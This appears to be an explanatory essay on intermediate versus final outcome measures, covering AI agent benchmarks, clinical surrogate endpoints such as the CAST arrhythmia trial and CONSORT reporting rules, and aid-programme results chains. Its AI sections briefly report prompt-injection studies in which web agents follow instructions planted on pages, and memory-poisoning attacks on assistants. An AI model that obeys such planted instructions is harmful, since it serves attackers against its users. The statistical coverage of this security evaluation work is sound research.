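# Reporting intermediate and final outcomes in evaluations of AI capability and safety

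## What intermediate measures and final outcomes are and why the choice matters

Evaluations of AI systems measure what a system can do, or how safely it does it, so that developers, customers and governments can decide how to use it. Many test tasks take several steps, so an evaluator can report how far the system got or whether it finished. These two results may differ widely. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser for a user, on web pages where an attacker's instructions had been planted. The agents began following the attacker's instructions in 16 to 86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 0 to 17%.

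The *final outcome* of an evaluation is the event or state that people want to learn about, such as a finished job, a completed attack or a patient's survival. An *intermediate measure* is a quantity that the evaluator observes on the way to that outcome, such as steps completed, tests passed or attacks started. The *headline measure* is the number the authors put in the title, abstract, summary or main chart. It can be either kind, and it is usually the only number readers remember.

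The *conversion rate* is the share of runs reaching an intermediate point that go on to reach the final outcome. We can calculate it from the figures in *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must travel to a series of required stops. Of two language models in the comparison, Gemini reached its first stop on 70.0% of the 180 tasks and Sol on 67.8%. Gemini then failed after the first stop on 43.3% of all tasks, and Sol on 23.9%. Gemini therefore completed 26.7% of tasks and Sol 43.9%, which makes their conversion rates 38% and 65%. Ranking the models by first stops would put Gemini slightly ahead, even though Sol completed more tasks. Some of the late failures may be runs that visited every stop, because the benchmark also requires the agent to make an accepted claim that it has finished.

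Which outcome counts as final depends on the question. For example, an AI system might write a fix for a software bug. If a researcher wants to know whether the system can satisfy a set of automated tests, the test result is the final outcome. For the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, passing the tests is a step toward merging the code. The company that runs the software cares whether the fix works in use months later, so for the company the merge is also an intermediate measure.

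*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support agent. An offline test scores whether each sampled reply resolves the ticket correctly. The company wants to know whether the customer's problem went away, with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. Even a scorer that agrees with human judges about individual replies may be of little use for deciding whether to release a change. For that decision, changes that raise the offline score must also tend to raise the resolution rate, and the company needs a record of both measures for past changes to check this. Schultzberg tried the approach on 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of a media site's past experiments. The link between score and outcome was so weak that, under the decision rule, every change went to a live trial.

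### The arithmetic of a chain

Some of the gap between progress and completion is plain arithmetic. Suppose a task has n steps in a fixed order, the system succeeds at each with probability p whatever happened before, and the run stops at its first failure. All n steps must succeed for the run to finish, so the completion rate is p^n. For the mean number of steps completed, note that a run gets through at least k steps with probability p^k. Adding these up for k = 1 to n gives p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p), and dividing by n gives the mean share of steps completed:

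p(1 − p^n) / (n(1 − p))

With ten steps and p = 0.9, 35% of runs finish and the average run completes 5.9 of the 10 steps. With 32 steps and p = 0.95, 19% finish and the average run completes 15.3 of the 32.

| Steps (n) | Success per step (p) | Runs that finish | Mean steps completed | Mean share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 35% | 5.9 | 59% |
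| 10 | 0.95 | 60% | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90% | 9.5 | 95% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 48% |

The relative gap between the share of steps completed and the completion rate is very large for weak systems and nearly closes as p approaches one. It also widens as tasks get longer. At p = 0.95, the mean number of steps completed never exceeds 19, however long the task, so the share of steps completed falls roughly in proportion to 1/n while the completion rate falls exponentially.

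The same formula shows how an intermediate measure can understate a change. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the task length at which the success rate drops to a level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 is barely visible on a chart of step accuracy, but it doubles the task length at which half the runs succeed, from about 69 steps to about 138.

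Real tasks depart from this model in several ways, one of which is that their steps differ in difficulty. If nine of ten steps succeed with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.38, about 35% of runs finish, the same as when every step succeeds with probability 0.9. The average run completes 8.9 steps if the hard step comes last and 3.6 if it comes first. An evaluator therefore can't infer the completion rate from the average share of steps completed without knowing where the hard steps are.

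Steps can also succeed or fail together because they share a cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task in which both steps succeed when a hidden condition holds and fail when it does not. If the condition holds in a fraction r of runs, each step has success rate r, and so does the whole task. With r = 0.1, the task succeeds in 10% of runs, while multiplying the two step rates would give r², or 1%.

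Dependence between steps can also lower success on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied dictionary, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, although models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If steps were independent, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. Across all ten models tested, however, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly one third expected if steps were independent. Perhaps some agents notice and repair their mistakes, in which case a failed step does not end the run.

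Researchers have not settled how these departures add up on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses tasks with known human completion times. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a more flexible curve fitted by Gus Hamilton showed every model's failure rate falling over the course of a task.

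Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this sort cannot show whether the failure rate declines during a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Under assumptions that METR's data cannot verify, they are evidence against a declining rate for the five frontier models in one data release, while in a later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The chain formula gives a reasonable first guess, but it is a poor substitute for running the task to the end.

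### Why evaluators measure the way there

Final outcomes can be hard to observe. Medical researchers often use surrogate endpoints, intermediate measures that take the place of outcomes such as survival, when the real endpoint is "rare, delayed, or costly to observe" (*SurroPilot*, 2026). But a treatment may improve the surrogate and still harm the patient (*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, 2026).

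Other outcomes are too dangerous to bring about, such as a novice making a pathogen with an AI system's help. Even where a safe simulation exists, complete successes may be so rare that a test of practical size records none. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore sometimes divide a task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and run it a few times there. The conclusions they can draw depend on what happens after a failure in the real task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider four milestones with ten failures out of ten at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better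 in deployment than it did from the prepared states, which the test cannot check.

The choice also matters because a score stuck at zero does not show progress. In the table above, an improvement from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7 more than doubles the mean number of steps completed. But the completion rate rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%, so a test of 20 runs would still record no success more often than not. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, found a similar pattern in models that are now old. On questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs that take up to seven steps, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then climbed sharply. A regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger ones' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which in the zodiac questions was a simple division.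 Son and colleagues suspect that the sudden jump came from errors accumulating across steps. The chain arithmetic makes that plausible, though they did not test it by splitting the tasks further.

Benchmark designers respond with *partial credit*, a score above zero for a task that the system did not finish. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on gathering and presenting information, calls the success rate alone "too coarse" for tasks this hard. Its tasks have *checkpoints*, defined points that a grader can mark as reached or not, and each checkpoint contains several steps. The success rate requires every step in the task to be correct. A looser measure is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct, and a still looser one averages the fraction of correct steps across checkpoints. If a task has two checkpoints of four steps each, and an agent gets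 all of one right and three steps of the other, it scores 0% on the strictest measure, 50% on the next and 88% on the loosest.

Intermediate measures also show where failures occur. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security test in which the model Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information from an earlier stage. Checkpoints showed that it had usually not reached the stage where it would have obtained that information. Sometimes a stage can be measured only if it is tested separately. In *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks that plant false memories in AI assistants, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage on its own because some models let too few attacks through the first stage to give a usable sample for the next.

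However, intermediate measures require somebody to decide what counts as a step. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that judgments of individual steps are sensitive to how the labels are defined and to the judge's biases. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) offers a sensible compromise by making completion of the whole task the primary measure while considering any single headline metric insufficient.

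### How selective use inflates a result

When a study has many measures, its authors can lead with the most flattering one. Suppose an AI system makes no difference to any of ten independent measures, and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck. The chance that none does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* gives the same figure.

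The 40% includes false findings of harm, which an author seeking a favourable result would not put in the abstract. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only false findings in the treatment's favour and gives about 22% for ten independent endpoints. Correlation between the measures can lower the figure further, and scores from the same runs of the same benchmark will usually correlate. Selecting the largest estimate also tends to overstate the effect. When there is no true effect on any measure, the largest of ten independent estimates is on average about 1.5 standard errors above zero.

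Changing the denominator can also inflate a reported success rate. Gemini completed 26.7% of the tasks in *Mine Odyssey*. Excluding the runs that never reached a first stop raises its completion rate to 38%, even though it finished no more tasks. The 38% is valid if reported as a conversion rate, but not as a success rate. *Mine Odyssey* avoids this problem by using all 180 tasks as the denominator for every rate.

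The unit being counted can also vary. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that an "attack success rate" is generally the share of attack *goals* that the attacker met, often with many tries allowed per goal, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions are frequently ambiguous, so a reader may be unable to tell which rate is being reported.

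The names of measures can also mislead readers. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for web agents, defines its "partial completion rate" as the share of tasks on which at least one check succeeds. On a task with five checks, an agent that passes one gets the same credit as an agent that passes four. The paper provides this definition, but if a press release shortens the name to "completion rate", readers can't detect the mistake from the number alone. The main chart in *WASP* labels its two measures "intermediate" and "end-to-end" attack success rate, and a reader who drops the qualifier can quote the larger number as the rate at which attackers achieved their goals.

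## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials and the rules for reporting them

Medical researchers have used intermediate measures for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they have developed ways to test whether a surrogate endpoint can stand in for the final outcome. The best-known failure of a surrogate occurred in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which drugs that corrected patients' irregular heartbeats more than doubled their death rate.

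### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Ventricular arrhythmia carries an almost fourfold higher risk of death from cardiac complications, particularly sudden death, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996). Doctors therefore reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths. Hospitals treated the extra beats for two decades without trial evidence, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

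By the 1980s, the drugs encainide and flecainide could suppress the beats effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both without a trial testing whether they reduced deaths. In 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

Some experts had doubted the reasoning. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* retells Holman's account of a conference the FDA and drug companies held to decide which endpoint the approval trials should use. In that account, the panel chose suppression despite obvious disagreement among those present. The FDA accepted the choice, although several of its members acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a therapeutic effect.

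The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) then paid for a trial that counted deaths. Patients could enter between six days and two years after a heart attack if they had at least six premature beats an hour and a limited ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, every patient first took a study drug without blinding, which was an unusual step. Only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo for the main comparison. A drug had therefore already worked for everyone in that comparison, as judged by the surrogate.

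The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers the period to the end of March 1989. The investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and achieved suppression in 1,727 of them, or 75%. They compared encainide or flecainide with placebo in 1,455 of these. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs had died, against 3.0% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

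The final analysis, which Journal Watch summarised in 1991, included some further patients and deaths:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **Preliminary report** | 730 patients | 725 patients |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **Final analysis** | 755 patients | 743 patients |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
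| Deaths from other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs increased deaths from the cause they were supposed to prevent. The harm did not show up in other intermediate measures either, since fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. They continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

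CAST enrolled a narrow group of patients, and its investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the results applied to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning, based on CAST, against using flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors have often applied the warning to heart conditions the trial did not study.

### Why correlation is not enough

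Patients with fewer premature beats did die less often, but this did not mean that a drug that reduced premature beats would reduce deaths. Fleming and DeMets make the general point that correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a surrogate for it.

An invented example shows how a drug can improve a surrogate that predicts death and still kill more patients. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent premature beats die within a year, compared with 2.5% of patients without them, and a drug raises the share of patients without them from 20% to 80%. If the drug affected deaths only by stopping the beats, mortality would fall from 8.5% to 4%. But suppose it also adds six percentage points to every patient's risk through another mechanism. Then 10% of treated patients die, compared with 8.5% on placebo. Among treated patients, 8.5% of those without frequent premature beats die, compared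 with 16% of those who have them. The surrogate and the outcome stay correlated in both groups, and a doctor who looked only at treated patients would see the "responders" doing better.

Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams of how a surrogate can fail:

| Diagram | Causal structure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A | The disease causes both the surrogate and the final outcome, but the surrogate does not lie on the path to the outcome | Changing the surrogate leaves the outcome as it was |
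| B | The disease reaches the outcome by several paths, and the treatment acts only on the one through the surrogate | The surrogate overstates the benefit |
| C | The treatment acts on a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate does not respond to its effect | Researchers miss a real benefit |
| D | The treatment affects the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease | The treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the patient |

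They considered the mechanisms in diagram D the most plausible explanation for most failures of surrogate endpoints. Sodium fluoride, once a common treatment for osteoporosis, is an example. In a four-year trial of 202 women, it raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and 72 other fractures, compared with 136 and 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that the new bone was brittle.

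A surrogate endpoint can be misleading for some treatments and reliable for others, as with cholesterol. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which older treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%.

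Surrogate endpoints can also miss a benefit, as in diagram C. Children with chronic granulomatous disease suffer repeated infections because their immune cells engulf microbes without killing them. Researchers planned a short trial of interferon-gamma that would measure only whether the cells killed more bacteria, but before it began they lengthened it to count infections. The treatment cut the rate of serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures, so the original design would have led them to discard an effective drug.

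A conclusion drawn from a surrogate can be wrong even in the best case, where the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. A noisy measurement may hide an effect, and a statistically significant change in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to matter to the patient.

### Prentice's criteria

Trials usually test a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of the null hypothesis is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for the final outcome.

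Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the final outcome. In simplified form, the two main criteria are:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the final outcome. The second means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Prentice wrote both for events that unfold over time, using the rate λ at which the final outcome occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it, and the history S(t) of the surrogate up to then:

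λ(t; S(t), Z) = λ(t; S(t))

λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

To see why the first criterion helps, split the risk of the final outcome by the value s that the surrogate takes:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The first criterion removes Z from the first factor on the right. If the treatment also has no effect on the surrogate, Z drops out of the second factor too, so the treatment has no effect on the risk of the outcome. The invented drug above violates the first criterion, because patients without premature beats die at a rate of 8.5% on the drug and 2.5% on placebo.

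Drug developers want to make the reverse inference, from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on the final outcome, which requires further conditions. For example, a surrogate might have low, middle and high values that carry death risks of 2%, 6% and 10%. If a treatment moves a tenth of all patients from middle to low and another tenth from middle to high, it changes the surrogate but not the overall death rate. Prentice recognised this problem and added a condition to exclude effects that cancel out. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* stresses that, contrary to popular belief, the criterion alone does not justify the reverse inference. The cancellation cannot happen if the surrogate has only two values, which fits the observation by Molenberghs (2002) that the operational criteria match Prentice's definition only for binary endpoints.

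The first criterion is also very demanding, as Prentice's own example of breast cancer screening shows. Trials that wait for deaths take years, so researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it cause almost no deaths. But broadening it makes it harder to meet a second requirement, that a woman with advanced cancer has the same risk of dying whether or not she was in the screening programme.

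Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. He also insisted that a surrogate is valid only for a particular comparison of treatments. Blood pressure readings might work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but they would be a poor way to evaluate a drug that lowers cholesterol.

### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers can rarely confirm Prentice's first criterion from a single trial, because they would have to show that no effect of treatment remains after accounting for the surrogate. They now prefer to analyze many trials that measured both endpoints. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, distinguish two kinds of association. At the *individual level*, patients with better surrogate results have better final outcomes, which was the only kind of support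 for the surrogate in CAST. At the *trial level*, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the final outcome.

The basic calculation is a regression with one point for each trial. If aᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i and bᵢ its effect on the final outcome, the analyst fits

bᵢ = c + d × aᵢ + error

The slope d is the change in the final effect per unit change in the surrogate effect. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in final effects that the surrogate effects account for. An R² near one means the surrogate would have closely predicted the results of the past trials.

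*Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) applies the method to 15 breast cancer trials. PFS2 is the time from the start of a trial until the cancer worsens for a second time, on the next treatment, or the patient dies. The analysis used the logarithms of *hazard ratios*, which compare the rate of events under treatment with the rate in the control group. R² was 0.51 and the slope was 0.53. If the fitted line passes through the point of no effect on either measure, a treatment that reduced the hazard of a PFS2 event by 30% would be expected to reduce the hazard of death by about 17%. But in the nine trials with long-term survival results, R² fell to 0.31 and the slope was no longer statistically significant.

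The minimum acceptable R² is a matter of judgment. According to *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, the German institute IQWiG calls a correlation high only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85. For PFS2, the estimated correlation was 0.71 and the lower end was 0.20. Manyara and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 52% of the surrogates used in cancer trials had a trial-level correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less, and 23% reached 0.85.

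A more practical number is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a statistically significant benefit on the final outcome. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* calculated it for disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. A large future trial would need a hazard ratio of about 0.66 or lower, and a small one about 0.46. A new drug could therefore produce a statistically significant 25% reduction in recurrences and deaths and still fall short of predicting longer survival. The study also tested its equation on a Spanish trial that was not in the model's data. The equation predicted a hazard ratio for death of 0.53, and the actual hazard ratio was 0.38. This was within the prediction interval, but the interval was wide, from 0.34 to 0.83, which means the predicted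 reduction in the risk of death could be anywhere from about two thirds to 17%.

This is essentially the check that Schultzberg ran on past product changes. It has the same weakness, because a relationship that held for past treatments may not hold for a new one. Blood pressure is among the best-supported surrogates in medicine. An analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants found that larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But Manyara and colleagues caution that this evidence does not establish blood pressure as a surrogate for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by destroying nerves near the kidneys. The method reduces the risk of another CAST, but a drug with a new and harmful side effect would still not fit the relationship found in past trials.

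### Faster trials and accelerated approval

Despite these problems, researchers use surrogates because the alternative is often a much larger trial. Suppose 3% of patients in a control group die during a trial, and a treatment reduces that by a fifth, to 2.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the trial needs about 11,500 patients in each group. If 30% of control patients have a surrogate event and the treatment also reduces that by a fifth, about 860 per group are enough. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer that could have needed more than 50,000 men if it had counted deaths or symptomatic disease. Using biopsy results cut the number to a third of that.

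Surrogates also produce results sooner, which matters to patients who have a fatal disease and no good treatment. For rare diseases, there may never be enough patients for a trial of survival. Manyara and colleagues report that between 20% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition of a surrogate. Even Fleming and DeMets, who sharply criticized the use of surrogates in the final trials before approval, recommended them for the smaller phase 2 trials used to decide whether to test a drug in a large trial. A wrong result in phase 2 leads to a wasted trial or an abandoned drug, but doctors don't prescribe the treatment based on it.

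The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints at two standards of evidence. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (2026) explains that a "validated" surrogate can support ordinary approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell the drug while further trials test whether it helps.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still pending. *Assessment of the Clinical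 Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined 93 approvals from 1992 to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer overall survival for 19 of these, and for another 19 the confirmatory trial had measured the same surrogate again.

A lack of evidence that a drug extends life does not always mean the drug failed. Some trials were unfinished, and a survival benefit can be hidden when patients in the control group switch to the new drug as their disease worsens. For the drugs that did work, accelerated approval gave patients access years earlier. However, fewer than half of the accelerated approvals had evidence of longer survival, so doctors could not rely on approval alone to tell patients that a drug would extend their lives.

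Confirmatory trials sometimes show that a drug is harmful. The FDA conditionally approved flosequinan for heart failure because it helped patients exercise, and required a trial of its effect on mortality. That trial found a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

### What a trial report must contain

The oldest protection against selective reporting is to name a *primary outcome* before the trial begins. Researchers use it to calculate how many patients the trial needs, and they base their main conclusion on it. Naming it only as "blood pressure" is too vague. Manyara and colleagues divide a full definition into five parts. In one of their examples, these are the domain (blood pressure), the specific measurement (daytime systolic pressure from a portable monitor), the metric (change from baseline), the method of aggregation (the mean) and the time point (two months).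 A researcher who could choose afterwards between two measurements, two metrics and three time points would have 12 results to pick from.

CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is the checklist that leading medical journals expect authors to follow. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) updated it in the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which has 30 items. Four of its requirements bear directly on the choice of a headline measure:

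- Authors must give the prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, with the measurement, metric, method of aggregation and time point for each.
- They must report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcome or analysis that they had not prespecified, and give the reason.
- They must tell readers where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, so that anyone can compare the plan with the report.
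- They must report results in each group for every primary and secondary outcome, with the size and precision of the effect. For yes-or-no outcomes this means both absolute and relative effects.

A trial can meet all of these requirements and still mislead readers if its prespecified primary outcome is a weak surrogate. CONSORT-Surrogate, published in 2024, addresses that case. It modifies nine items of the previous checklist, CONSORT 2010, and adds two:

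| Part of the report | Item | What authors must report |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1b.1 | That the primary outcome is a surrogate, and which final outcome it replaces |
| Introduction | 2.1 | The same two facts |
| Methods | 6a.1 | The practical or scientific reason for using a surrogate |
| Methods | 6a.2 | The evidence that the surrogate is valid, or the lack of it, including for this treatment, disease and population |
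| Methods | 7a.1 | Whether the sample size rests on the smallest surrogate effect that would predict a benefit on the final outcome |
| Results | 17a.1 | The effect on every component, if the primary outcome combines a surrogate with other events |
| Discussion | 22.1 | What the result means given the surrogate's known validity, and the likely balance of benefit and risk |
| Discussion | 22.2 | Whether the trial was large and long enough to capture harms |
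| Discussion | 22.3 | Plans to verify the result on the final outcome |
| Other information (new) | 26.1 | Whether and how participants learned, before enrolling, that the trial would judge the treatment by a surrogate |
| Other information (new) | 26.2 | How other researchers can obtain the data, if the trial recorded both the surrogate and the final outcome |

The abstract is the most important place to identify an outcome as a surrogate, since some readers make decisions from the abstract alone. Under the extension, titles still only have to identify the study as a randomised trial, so a title may report an improvement in a surrogate without labelling it as one.

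Manyara and colleagues quote a justification that they judge inadequate for item 6a.2. It comes from a trial of a drug that lowers parathyroid hormone, and it says that patients with high levels of the hormone die more often. This is individual-level evidence, the same kind that supported the suppression of premature beats. A stronger justification would cite trials in which larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on the final outcome, and give the slope and R² of that relationship with their uncertainty.

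For the discussion section, the reporting rules recommend that trials record the final outcome as a secondary measure, even when they are too small to show whether the treatment affects it. This proved useful in the BELLINI trial, which tested the drug venetoclax in people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug improved the primary outcome, progression-free survival, which is the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies. Because the investigators had also recorded overall survival, they found that more patients were dying on the drug and ended the trial early.

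Item 26.1, on telling participants about the surrogate, may be the furthest from current practice. Manyara and colleagues searched for a trial report that described doing this, found none, and wrote an example themselves.

The companion checklist covers protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial starts. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) modifies nine items of SPIRIT 2013, the standard protocol checklist. Researchers must justify the surrogate and describe the evidence for its validity while they can still choose a different endpoint. Ethics committees and funders can also object at that stage, whereas journal editors see the surrogate only after the money has been spent.

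Both extensions are rules about disclosure. They do not forbid weak surrogates, set a minimum R² or require researchers to redesign a trial. An author can comply by stating that no evidence of the surrogate's validity exists.

### How well researchers follow the rules

Disclosure of this kind was uncommon before the extensions. In an analysis cited by Manyara and colleagues, only 37 (34%) of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the primary outcome discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

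Researchers have also complied poorly with the older rule, to report the outcomes named in advance. *Outcome switching* means reporting a different main result from the one named in advance, without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. It compared the published outcomes of each of the 67 trials with the protocol or registry entry. On average, trials correctly reported 76% of their prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes.

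The team found discrepancies that needed correction in 58 trials, or 87%. This figure overstates the problem for headline results, because a trial counted even if its only discrepancy was an undeclared change to a secondary outcome. The 76% of primary outcomes reported correctly is a better guide, but it still leaves about one primary outcome in four missing or misreported in journals that had promised to prevent this. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

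Authors can also report the right primary outcome but draw attention away from it. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) studied this practice, known as *spin*, in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*. They searched reports of 72 trials with no significant difference in the primary outcome for wording that presented the treatment as beneficial, for example by stressing a secondary outcome or a subgroup with a better result. They found spin in 18% of titles, 38% of the results sections of abstracts and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions. All 72 papers included the nonsignificant primary result, but someone who read only the abstract's conclusion would have seen a favourable account of the treatment in more than half of them.

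## Outputs and lasting outcomes in schooling and aid programmes

Social programmes face the same problem that surrogate endpoints pose in medicine. Within months, a government can count the laptops it has delivered, but it may wait ten years to learn whether the pupils who received them finished school. Aid agencies describe the steps from a programme's resources to its goals with a *results chain*, the sequence of causes and effects supposed to connect them.

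### The results chain

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes widely used definitions of the five stages. The middle column of the table below follows the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), and the last column applies the definitions to a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren in Peru.

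| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The money, people, materials and institutions that a programme uses | Laptops bought for about $200 each |
| Activities | The work that turns inputs into outputs | Distributing the laptops and training teachers |
| Outputs | The products and services that result, and the changes in knowledge or skills that the activities produce | A laptop for every pupil, and pupils who can use it |
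| Outcomes | The short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs | More computer use in lessons, and better reading and maths |
| Impacts | The longer-term or higher-level effects, intended or not | More pupils finishing school and going to university |

Each link depends on assumptions, which the OECD treats as necessary for one stage to lead to the next. For laptops to improve maths, teachers have to use them in maths lessons, and pupils have to learn more from those lessons than they would from ordinary ones.

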